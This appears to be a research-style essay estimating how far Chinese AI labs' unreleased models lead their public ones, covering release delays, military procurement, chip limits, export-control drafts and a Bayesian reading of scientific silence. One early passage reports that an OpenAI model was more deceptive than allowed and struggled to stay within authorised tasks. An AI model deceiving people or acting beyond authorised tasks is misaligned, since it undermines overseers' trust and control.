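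Competition, however, pushes labs to release models sooner. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1, Opus 5.5 on September 22 and Fable 5.2 on November 9, while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. A lab that holds back its best model will lose customers if OpenAI releases a better one than the lab currently sells. This pressure is probably why delays have generally fallen from seven months for GPT-4 to roughly one to three months.

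### How much of the lead labs can use

A lab may not be able to put an unreleased model to work, for example because it is unfinished. In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but OpenAI said it would not release anything that good at mathematics for months. A research model like that can be far ahead in one subject and a poor assistant in most others.

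An unreleased model may also be unsafe. According to the Wall Street Journal, GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than OpenAI's standards allowed and had trouble staying within authorised tasks, which would make it a risky research assistant inside OpenAI too. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on how the company reviews models before its own staff use them. Such a review delays the lab's own use of a model as well as the public's.

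Cost also matters. In Anthropic's tests, Model 4 read an average of 2.5 million tokens and wrote about 70,000 per ordinary benchmark task. For agentic coding tasks, it read 10 million and wrote 94,000. At the list prices in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, these tasks would cost about $23 and $84 each, or less with discounts for repeated input. That is negligible for an important experiment but not for routine work.

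On the other hand, Anthropic's staff were using Model 4 in October. Its engineers also used Fable 5.2 before its release for software migrations they considered infeasible without it. Much of the internal lead therefore seems to have been usable, at least at Anthropic. If only half of u counts, the starting case gives 8 + 1.5 − 1 = 8.5 months instead of 10. Any Chinese internal lead should be reduced similarly, since unreleased Chinese models can be just as unfinished or expensive.

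In early December the US internal lead is probably small, perhaps two months, because OpenAI and Anthropic both released new flagships in November. With a public gap of five months, Chinese labs would need an unreleased model seven months ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro to match the best internal US model. If a US lab has finished something much better and the internal lead is five months, they would need a model ten months ahead.

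## Whether Chinese labs hold back a stronger tier

"Holding back" can mean four different things, so Alibaba's closed flagship and Moonshot's late release of weights are not in themselves signs that Chinese labs have much stronger models in reserve.

Anyone can pay to use a closed commercial flagship such as Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, and evaluators can test it, so it already counts towards the public gap even though nobody can download it.

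A lab can also have a finished model it hasn't launched, perhaps because it is still testing the model or finding the chips to serve it. Kimi K3.1 Pro was in this position shortly before October 23. Such a model adds to the Chinese internal lead until it launches a few weeks or months later.

A withheld tier would consist of models clearly stronger than anything their developers have released or acknowledged. Only two kinds of model could form one, internal research models that a lab uses for its own work and has no plans to sell, and secret state or military models that the government has built, or taken over from a lab, and keeps for itself.

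### Closed flagships and late weights

Alibaba kept Qwen3.7 closed, then said on July 19 that it would open Qwen3.8, according to The Strategist. *Alibaba says Qwen3.8 is the world’s No.2 AI model* (Constantin, 2026) noted that the company had not yet released benchmarks or weights, only a claim that the model was second to Claude Fable 5. Alibaba launched Qwen3.8-Max on August 3 and expected to open the weights the following week, according to *阿里正式发布Qwen3.8 其中最大尺寸模型Qwen3.8-Max预计下周开源* (祝, 2026). The weights went online late on August 12. 凤凰网 adds that Alibaba's hosted version has extra features for business use but runs on the same open model, so there is no sign that Alibaba is holding back a better Qwen3.8.

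A lab's open models can also overtake its closed ones within months. Alibaba kept Qwen3.7-Plus closed in the spring. On August 14 it opened Qwen3.8-27B, which has only 27 billion parameters, and said the new model was better overall than Qwen3.7-Plus, according to 第一财经's *阿里巴巴宣布开源Qwen3.8系列模型* (2026).

In the best-known cases, Chinese labs released the weights soon after launch: after 10 or 11 days for Kimi K3 (accounts of its launch date differ by a day), nine for Qwen3.8-Max and 12 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Customers could already use all three models through an API, so these delays didn't add to the Chinese internal lead. ChinaTalk staff writer Lily Ottinger suggested in the newsletter's *Kimi and Xi* that Moonshot's delay with K3 might mean labs were thinking harder about risk. Moonshot may also have wanted to be the only seller for a while, but it can't have gained much from this because it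 stopped accepting new subscribers after three days.

According to The Strategist, ChinaTalk noticed in April 2026 that several Chinese labs had begun to withhold the weights of their newest models, and concluded that the labs could no longer afford to train expensive models and give them away. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China take a similar view in a joint report from November, writing that "the monetization phase has begun". A company has to let customers use its best model to make money from it, so this trend makes more Chinese models closed but not secret.

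ByteDance is the most interesting case because it is rich and keeps its best models closed. In August it was discussing a model with more than five trillion parameters, nearly twice as many as K3, according to DoNews' *字节Seed*, a page of dated headlines about ByteDance's research team. TechNode's *ByteDance reorganizes Seed foundation-model team amid reported 5 trillion-parameter model plans* (2026) describes the model as planned, too. DoNews also reports that ByteDance's founder refuses to distill other companies' models and accepts that this has put ByteDance behind its competitors.

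### How far the open models understate China's best

If China's closed models were much better than its open ones, anyone who tested only downloadable models would underestimate the country's capabilities. The 2026 rankings show little sign of such a gap. In July, Kimi K3 came third on Artificial Analysis's index, behind only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). No closed Chinese model on the index beat it. In August, Qwen3.8-Max came fifth overall and second among open models with a score of 58, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. Artificial Analysis sometimes changes its tests, so this score isn't comparable with K3.1 Pro's 55 in October. In November, Alibaba's own charts put its closed Qwen4-Max well behind the open K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench.

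ByteDance's Seed 2.1 is the most likely exception. ByteDance launched it on June 23 and said it rivalled GPT-5.5 in three areas (杨, 2026, *字节豆包Seed2.1 正式发布*). If it matched GPT-5.5 overall, it would have scored about 158 on Epoch's ECI, 2.5 points above the estimate for K3. At 14 points a year, that gap is about two months of progress. Assuming it matched GPT-5.5 overall is generous, because ByteDance chose the tests.

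Looking only at open models therefore understated China's best by zero to two months last summer, and probably understates it by very little now. The same method would be badly wrong for the US, where the best open model is about half a year behind the closed ones.

### The case for a secret model

In July 2026, four ChinaTalk writers estimated what would happen once a Chinese lab built a model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos. *China's Mythos Moment* gives their estimates as percentages.

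| | Ordinary release | Limited access first, wider release later | Kept for the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan Schneider | 20 | 65 | 15 |
| Aqib Zakaria | 45 | 45 | 10 |
| Lily Ottinger | 35 | 45 | 20 |
| Irene Zhang | 30 | 25 | 45 |

Zhang makes the strongest case for a secret model. China kept its nuclear and satellite programme secret for years and built whole cities for defence factories in remote western regions. Zhang argues that a model would in many ways be easier to hide than a factory. Satellites can photograph a data centre, but the pictures don't show which chips are inside or how busy they are, and nobody outside China has a confident estimate of its AI computing power. In the *Kimi and Xi* discussion, Zhang adds that China has many labs, so the state could take one lab's best model while the others carried on competing abroad.

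Officials also have a motive to keep stronger models private, since a model that finds unknown software flaws is more valuable to a spy agency if nobody else has it. Schneider points out that the benefits of openness, such as good publicity, are spread thinly, while the harm falls on a security state that doesn't want its enemies to have the same tools. Reuters reported in July that Beijing was considering whether to bar some future models from public release. Even Tang Jie, a prominent developer who co-founded Z.ai, has defended having both open and closed models. According to The Strategist, he wrote in People's Daily in 2025 that they were "two legs" that together served the industry and national security.

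Zhang found another clue in October 2025 guidance, in which the Cyberspace Administration of China told government agencies not to put secrets into AI models that weren't cleared for secrets. This implies that cleared models exist. It is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a cleared model may be no better than the public one. An agency could download DeepSeek's weights, run them on a server with no internet connection and clear that system.

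Zakaria's main objection is that the government can't keep a model for itself unless it learns how good the model is before release, and Zakaria doesn't think regulators test for hacking ability. The lab would have to warn them, and they would have to believe it. Zhang replies that regulators talk to the labs informally and probably know more than the written rules suggest. But Zhang concedes that staffing a secret lab would be a problem, because China has few star researchers, they know each other, and many have worked abroad. Zhang therefore imagines the state absorbing part of Z.ai instead of building a secret lab from scratch.

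All four were forecasting a future event, so Zhang's 45% is not an estimate of the chance that a secret model exists today. The event may since have partly happened. By a rough estimate, Kimi K3.1 Pro passed Mythos Preview's general score in October. Moonshot released the weights, but first weakened the model's ability to write working exploits, which is the ability the four scenarios were about. Moonshot presumably still has the unweakened version or could recreate it. That makes K3.1 Pro the clearest known case of a Chinese lab having something stronger than it has published, though only in that one skill. How much stronger is unknown, and there is no public evidence that any state agency uses the stronger version.

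### What the Chinese military asks for

China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), publishes many of its requests to suppliers, and researchers have used them to learn which models it wants. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, has done the largest studies. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined thousands of requests from 2023 and 2024. McFaul and Bresnick then looked at language models in particular in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, and found PLA units asking for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and the speech-recognition company iFlytek. One unit wanted a DeepSeek system for translation, document writing and flight-path analysis, and another wanted DeepSeek for a cyber range, a network on which staff practise attacks.

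Some of these requests are for only a few chips. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for 16 Nvidia H100s for research with DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B. Both models are far smaller than their developers' flagships, and 16 chips is less than 1% of the 2,048 that DeepSeek used to train V3.

Other researchers have found much the same. In 2025 Reuters saw a dozen PLA tenders that mentioned DeepSeek and one that mentioned Qwen, according to the Taipei Times (2025). Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counts dozens of documents over six months that call for DeepSeek-based tools, and notes that private companies won most of the contracts. The two House committees traced the military's interest back to October 2024, when it wanted Z.ai's GLM models for an office network, according to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026). Their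 findings also include Kimi and MiniMax models for software development on isolated networks, according to *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026).

At least one Chinese language model was made specifically for the military. China Technosphere's *An Analysis of China's First Military LLM* describes a commercial product with versions from 7 billion to a little over 130 billion parameters that can work alongside DeepSeek. A regional command uses it to plan ammunition transport. The largest version needs only about six Huawei chips to run, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 21 times as many parameters. The military model is a specialist tool, and nothing suggests that it is ahead of the public frontier.

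Chinese military researchers also learn from American models. Reuters and the Jamestown Foundation reviewed more than 80 papers and patents and found widespread distillation of models, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's, into small systems that run locally. The original story is *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026), and *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026) gives the numbers. In *Artificial Eyes*, Recorded Future judges it very likely that the military adapts existing foreign and domestic models for intelligence work. Military researchers would have less need of Claude if they had access to a better Chinese model.

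All this evidence is limited because nobody would use a public website to find suppliers for a secret programme. McFaul and Bresnick warn that their documents don't support comprehensive claims about the military's AI. The documents show what ordinary units use, and those units might not know about a model held by an intelligence agency. On the wider question, the researchers' judgement counts for more than the documents. To their knowledge, commercial labs, not the government, are building China's most capable models.

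The most suggestive finding in the House report is that people linked to a military cyber-intelligence unit visited the Beijing headquarters of Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, several times, most recently in August. The committees had "moderate confidence" that this indicated a channel between the unit and the company, but did not say what the visitors discussed. The visits could have been about a secret model or about buying the public one.

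The committees' chairmen want tougher restrictions on Chinese AI, so they had a strong reason to publicise a hidden Chinese model if they knew of one. None of the report's five main findings mentions such a model, and one says that much of China's apparent progress depends on American models. However, the report has a classified annex that could discuss a hidden model, so the omission is only moderate evidence that Chinese labs aren't holding one back.

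### Chips, money and staff

Chinese labs have far less money and computing power than American ones. In testimony to Congress, Chan (2026) said that Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Chan also argued that Chinese policymakers care more about spreading AI through the economy than about building the most advanced system. A huge secret project would fit poorly with that goal.

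A secret training run is still possible despite the scarcity of chips. At V3's training speed, pre-training a model like DeepSeek-V4-Pro takes about 7.9 million GPU-hours, or 33 days on 10,000 chips. By Chan's figures, Huawei and Cambricon together planned to make about 1.25 million AI chips this year. Even allowing for weaker chips, the run would use a small share of that total and would be easy to miss.

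A research programme is much harder to hide than a single run. Final runs seem to take a small share of a lab's research computing: under 3% at MiniMax in 2025 and perhaps 8% at OpenAI in 2024. If a secret programme worked the same way, it would need

7.9 million ÷ 0.08 ≈ 99 million GPU-hours, or 7.9 million ÷ 0.03 ≈ 263 million

which would keep 11,000 to 30,000 chips busy for a whole year. And that would only produce another V4-Pro, which anyone can already download. A secret team could save a great deal by starting from published weights and recipes, as Moonshot did when it turned K3 into K3.1 Pro with more post-training. So it would be fairly cheap to hide a specialised version of a public model, but very expensive to hide a whole generation of better ones.

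The known labs behave as if they are short of chips. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters story based on anonymous sources, reports that Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and expects this to grow to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing. Since November 19, the US has required licences for large amounts of overseas computing on advanced American chips. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about three trillion parameters, in November, but it has not finished training the model, and one source said the new rule could delay the launch into 2027. On November 23 Z.ai instead released GLM-5.4, built on an existing 750-billion-parameter model. A lab with a much stronger finished model in reserve could release that model instead of waiting for chips to train a new one.

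The labs' interest in American models points the same way. Moonshot has begun to distill Google's and Meta's models because OpenAI and Anthropic have shut it out, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*. If Moonshot had a private model better than Google's, it could use that as the teacher. (It might still want a second teacher with different strengths, so this isn't conclusive.)

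Labs also have a financial incentive to show their best work. DeepSeek hired underwriters in September for a Shanghai listing, at a valuation of about $74 billion (Peng (2026), in *DeepSeek Ships V4.1-Flash, Enflame Goes Public, and Anthropic's New Accusation*), and in October it was raising at least $12 billion (Peng (2026), in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*). It could show investors a secret model in private, but a recording of an earlier investor meeting leaked, so the model might not stay secret. Z.ai had an even stronger incentive in July, after its shares had fallen 45% in a month, which Schneider put down at least partly to Kimi K3. Releasing a finished model well ahead of K3 would have been the obvious response, but Z.ai didn't release one. If anything, Chinese companies exaggerate their capabilities. Schneider describes the security company Qihoo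 360 trying to convince everyone that it had a Mythos-class system too powerful for general release.

Finally, people in the industry change jobs and talk. More than 70 people left ByteDance's Seed team in about a year, and 30 of them went to Tencent, according to DoNews. The press learned the size of GLM-5.5, Moonshot's expected schedule and ByteDance's five-trillion-parameter plan long before any launch. A commercial lab that had trained an extraordinary model would struggle to keep it secret for half a year. A state project could keep the secret more easily, because it could vet its researchers and take away their passports, as Zhang imagines.

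### How well each explanation fits

There are three main possibilities. Chinese labs may be releasing models close to their best, with ordinary delays. A company may be hiding a model at least half a year ahead of its public one. Or the state may have a secret model better than any public Chinese one. The table shows how well each possibility fits what outsiders have seen.

| Observation | Labs release nearly their best | A company hides a much better model | The state has a better model |
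|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.5 is late, and Moonshot expects longer intervals without overseas chips | Expected | Surprising | Expected |
| Z.ai had no answer when its shares fell | Expected | Surprising, at least for Z.ai | Possible |
| Moonshot turned to Google's and Meta's models | Expected | Slightly surprising | Expected |
| Ordinary military units ask for public models | Expected | Expected | Slightly surprising |
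| Military cyber staff visited Zhipu | Possible | Possible | Expected |
| Moonshot weakened K3.1 Pro's hacking before release | Possible | Possible | Expected |
| Nobody has leaked a secret model | Expected | Surprising | Only slightly surprising |

The last row shows why the same silence can mean different things. Bayes' rule says that

new odds = old odds × P(no leak, if the model exists) / P(no leak, if it doesn't)

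This example assumes a 10% chance that a particular hidden model exists, and that nobody would leak a model that doesn't. The leak rates are invented. If a company's secret had a 70% chance of leaking by now, the lack of leaks lowers the chance that the model exists to about 3%. If a state secret had only a 20% chance of leaking, the chance falls to about 8%. The lack of leaks is therefore almost no evidence against a state model for anyone who thinks the state keeps secrets well.

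There is therefore perhaps a 5% chance that a Chinese company has an unacknowledged model half a year ahead of K3.1 Pro. The chance that the state has a model that good is probably similar, but that estimate is closer to a guess, because most of the evidence against it comes from places where a secret programme wouldn't appear. It is probably more likely than not that some agency has privately built a hacking model from public weights. Such a model would matter a lot for cyber security but would be little evidence of whether China had caught up in general.

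Chinese labs' internal models are probably usually between zero and two months ahead of their public ones. Moonshot released its best known model only in October, and Z.ai is still training its next one. If we assume a one-month lead for China and use the earlier estimates of a five-month public gap and a two-month US internal lead, the gap between US and Chinese internal models is 5 + 2 − 1 = 6 months.

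The effects of the new chip rule could change these estimates considerably. If Moonshot loses its overseas computing and its next big release takes a year, it probably had little in reserve. If it keeps releasing large improvements every six months, it may have been holding back finished models, though it may also have found other chips. Financial accounts published for a share listing could also change the estimates if they showed research spending far beyond what a lab's known models could explain.

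The best evidence of a secret state model would be a group of well-known researchers who suddenly stopped publishing and didn't turn up at another company, or a military order for tens of thousands of advanced chips in one place. A wave of unusually sophisticated cyberattacks would be harder to interpret. As Ottinger notes, the Chinese government has systematically collected previously unknown software flaws for years, so it could launch such attacks without a secret model.

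## Chinese export rules and what silence would show

Until this autumn, Chinese labs mostly decided for themselves which models to publish. On October 16, 2026, two Chinese ministries proposed export controls on the country's most capable models and told companies to start registering exports immediately. The draft is milder than many headlines suggested, but it would give the government a say before new weights are published. Officials could use that to hide strong models from outsiders.

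### From Xi's speech to the draft

In a July speech, Xi Jinping endorsed "open source and openness" in the first of four points. The second called for AI to be secure and controllable, and Xi ended by asking for better safeguards against losing control of it (Webster, 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*). Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, thinks the government wants both openness and control and had not yet decided how to balance them.

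The same month, Reuters reported that the commerce ministry was discussing with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai limits on foreign access to China's best models. The limits could apply to open-weight, closed and unreleased models, according to Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies*. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* describes options ranging from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

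Officials also suggested making the theft or leak of proprietary AI an offence under national security law. That would make the absence of leaks weaker evidence that no secret model exists. In the earlier example, with a 70% chance of a leak, silence cut the probability of a secret company model from 10% to about 3%. If harsher penalties reduced the chance of a leak to 40%, silence would cut the probability only to about 6%.

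The October draft is closer to light registration than to a ban. 玉渊谭天's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, from a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, reports that officials began preparing it in the first half of the year and consulted leading companies. Lawyers who took part told the account that the final text reflected many of the companies' concerns.

### What the draft would control

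In their announcement, the ministries propose adding 40 technologies to China's export control catalogue. Of these, 23 concern AI, including models, agents and computing clusters, and the rest concern solar power and biomedicine. According to CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), the catalogue separates "prohibited" technologies, which companies may not export under any circumstances, from "restricted" ones, which they can apply for a licence to export.

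Some of the rules for large models depend on the training data. The draft would prohibit the export of models trained on "core data" and restrict the export of those trained on "important data", whatever their size. These are the two most sensitive categories in China's data security law. The draft would also prohibit exports of AI technology for generating malicious code, and of high-performance agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work.

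Other rules depend on how large or capable the model is. The draft would restrict exports of a large model's core technology, including its weights and source code, if the model meets any one of three conditions:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- its capabilities rank in the world's top ten

According to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's closed ERNIE 5.0 all exceed the size limit. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is below it, with 1.6 trillion parameters, but 荣 puts the model in the global top ten. The compute threshold is the same as California's and probably covers none of the well-known Chinese models.

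The size limit is a crude measure of capability, and a lab could avoid it by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters. The ranking condition makes more sense but is hard to apply to an unreleased model, because only its developer has tested it. Officials would at least learn from registration that a release was coming. But test scores aren't among the main items on the form, which are the exporter, the recipient, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected price.

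### Whether a first release counts as already public

The draft exempts technology that has already entered the public domain through open source or academic papers. The exemption covers the weights of Kimi K3, which anyone can already download, but it can't cover the first release of a new model's weights, because they aren't yet public.

A spokesperson for China's commerce ministry said that companies open-sourcing AI technology would get automatic licences, with approval more or less on filing. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) distinguishes past releases, which are outside the controls, from future ones, which can get an automatic licence.

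The table shows how the draft would treat different ways of sharing a restricted model with foreigners.

| What the lab does | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Sells access through an API, app or website | Not an export of the model |
| Leaves already published weights online | Outside the controls |
| Publishes new weights | Automatic licence |
| Runs the model on its own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence |
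| Installs the model on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence |

The rules are less clear about technical reports. The exemption covers papers that are already public, but the spokesperson's list of activities eligible for automatic licences doesn't include publishing a new one. The interim rule requires companies to register when they transfer ownership of a technology abroad, license it for use abroad or pass control of it to a foreign owner. Describing a training method in a paper does none of these things, so labs probably don't have to register their reports.

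Even if approval were automatic, each new release would still need a licence, so the ministry would know about it in advance and could stop granting approval automatically. Catherine Thorbecke's Straits Times column *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) similarly argues that Beijing is showing that it could cut off the supply of open models, but has not done so.

### Releases under the interim rule

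DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open releases by October 22, according to 玉渊谭天. The interim rule had taken effect only six days earlier, so registration can't have delayed them for long. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) notes that people outside China were already using DeepSeek's models, so the registration was not the company's first permission to operate abroad.

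Kimi K3.1 Pro is a better test because it is well above the size limit. Moonshot posted its weights about as soon after launch as it had with K3, so the rule didn't noticeably delay the strongest open Chinese model.

The draft export rules may have affected what Moonshot released. The company launched K3.1 Pro a week after the ministries proposed prohibiting exports of technology for generating malicious code, and it weakened the model's ability to write working exploits before publishing the weights. But Moonshot also had good reasons of its own not to give criminals a better hacking tool.

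The public comment period closed on November 15. The announcement set no date for the final catalogue, and the interim rule applies until the catalogue takes effect. The previous revision took about six months, from a draft in January 2025 to a final version that July. At that pace, the new catalogue would arrive in spring 2027. Alibaba has since published the weights of a small version of Qwen4-Max, but that is weak evidence of how officials will treat a flagship.

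### How licensing could hide progress

If the ministry began refusing licences for the strongest models, the published models would become a filtered sample. Their technical reports could be as detailed as before but would describe a smaller share of what Chinese labs could do.

Suppose the public gap is five months and the Chinese internal lead is one month, so the best internal Chinese model is four months behind the best released US model. Officials then block foreign access to any Chinese model less than five months behind the best released US model. Over the next year, Chinese labs gain four months on US labs.

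| | Now | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Public gap | 5 months | 5 months |
| US internal lead | 2 months | 2 months |
| Chinese internal lead | 1 month | 5 months |
| Internal gap | 6 months | 2 months |

An outsider who still assumed a one-month Chinese lead would calculate an internal gap of six months, three times the true figure. The published models would not reveal the mistake, although the outsider might find it odd that the public gap had stopped changing.

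The October draft couldn't cause this by itself, because it doesn't restrict API access. A lab that failed to get a licence for its weights could still sell access to the model abroad, and evaluators could test it much as they test Claude. They would lose the parameter count and the ability to run the model without its developer's safeguards, but they could still measure the public gap. The Chinese internal lead would grow only if officials also restricted foreign API access, as they discussed in July, or if the lab decided not to launch the model.

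Webster offers one reason why officials have tolerated open releases so far. Chinese labs are about six months behind, so any extraordinary danger will probably appear in an American model first, which gives Beijing time to block a similar Chinese release. If that is how officials think, their tolerance depends partly on China being behind. They would have the most reason to stop publication just as a Chinese lab caught up, which is when outsiders would most want to see its models. (They might settle for less than a ban. Webster notes that developers can also remove dangerous material from the training data or train a model to refuse certain requests.)

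### What Flyorov noticed in 1942

The best-known case of learning from scientific silence comes from nuclear physics. In 1940, the Soviet physicists Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split without being hit by a neutron. They sent a short report to the American journal *Physical Review*.

Early in 1942, while serving in the air force near Voronezh, Flyorov went to the university library there to see how foreign physicists had responded to his work. He found no response, and he noticed that the leading American and British researchers had stopped publishing on fission, although the subject had filled the journals two years earlier. He concluded that the work had become secret and that the Americans were probably trying to build a bomb. In April he wrote to Stalin and urged the Soviet Union to start its own programme.

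He was right about the secrecy. American physicists had agreed in 1940 to hold back papers on fission, and by the time he wrote, the US government was paying for serious work on a bomb. Soviet spies had already obtained British reports on the subject, so his letter wasn't the only evidence. Historians disagree about how much the letter influenced Stalin.

The inference worked because the silence had hardly any innocent explanation. Fission was the most exciting subject in physics, and scientists build careers on publishing, so a loss of interest would have been very strange. Many competing groups also stopped writing about it at about the same time, while journals kept printing papers on other subjects.

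Even so, Flyorov could infer from the silence that a project existed, but not how far it had got. The Americans didn't have a working reactor until December 1942, eight months after his letter.

### Why silence means less in AI

By Bayes' rule, silence is strong evidence of a secret advance only if silence would be unlikely without one. That was true in Flyorov's case. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the journals had a 90% chance of going quiet if there was a secret project and a 2% chance if there wasn't. The silence then multiplies the odds of a secret project by 45. Someone who had thought a project was 5% likely should now think it is about 70% likely.

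Suppose a Chinese lab stops publishing weights. It might do this 80% of the time if it had secretly pulled far ahead, and perhaps 40% of the time if it had not, because it wanted more revenue or worried about misuse. The decision would therefore only double the odds that the lab is far ahead, raising a 5% probability to about 10%.

Companies often have ordinary reasons for keeping a model closed. Earlier this year, Alibaba offered the strongest version of Qwen3.6 only through its API. Webster thinks the most likely explanation is commercial, since Alibaba has enough servers to run its own models and wants customers for its other cloud services. With Qwen3.8, Alibaba again published the weights of its largest model, and asked outside companies that served it for a share of their revenue. Anyone who took the closed Qwen3.6 as a sign of a breakthrough was wrong, and could have found out by testing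 it through the API.

The leading US labs have also been silent about their training methods for years, including when competitors were level with them. Once China's export rules are final, paperwork will be another innocent reason for a late release.

### Signs that disclosure is narrowing

An observer can still watch for changes, provided there is a baseline to compare them with.

| Change | Recent baseline | Ordinary explanation |
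|---|---|---|
| Reports leave out more | DeepSeek's V4 report lacks the GPU-hours that the V3 report gave | Secrecy towards competitors and US officials |
| Weights arrive later after the API launch | 9 to 12 days for K3, Qwen3.8-Max and K3.1 Pro | The lab wants to be the only seller for longer |
| Only small versions of flagships are open | Qwen4-Max's open version is about a seventieth of its size | The lab wants to sell access to the large one |
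| New open models stay just under 2 trillion parameters | K3, K3.1 Pro and Qwen3.8-Max are all above | Labs want to avoid paperwork |
| Foreigners lose API access to new flagships | Foreign customers can use K3.1 Pro | The lab is short of chips |

If one lab does one of these things, that is only weak evidence that it is hiding something. Moonshot, for instance, might hold back the next Kimi's weights for two months simply because it needs the money. The last change would hurt capability estimates most, because outsiders could no longer test the models at all.

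Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek have different commercial priorities, so they are unlikely to all stop publishing large models in the same month for business reasons. If they did all stop at once but kept publishing small models, the most likely cause would be a government order. Such an order would show that officials considered the large models valuable or dangerous, perhaps because of their hacking ability, but it wouldn't show that the models had overtaken American ones.

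The closest match to Flyorov's discovery would be a research topic that vanished from several labs' reports while they kept writing about everything else. DeepSeek's V4 report doesn't fit that pattern, because the company dropped hardware figures rather than a research topic.
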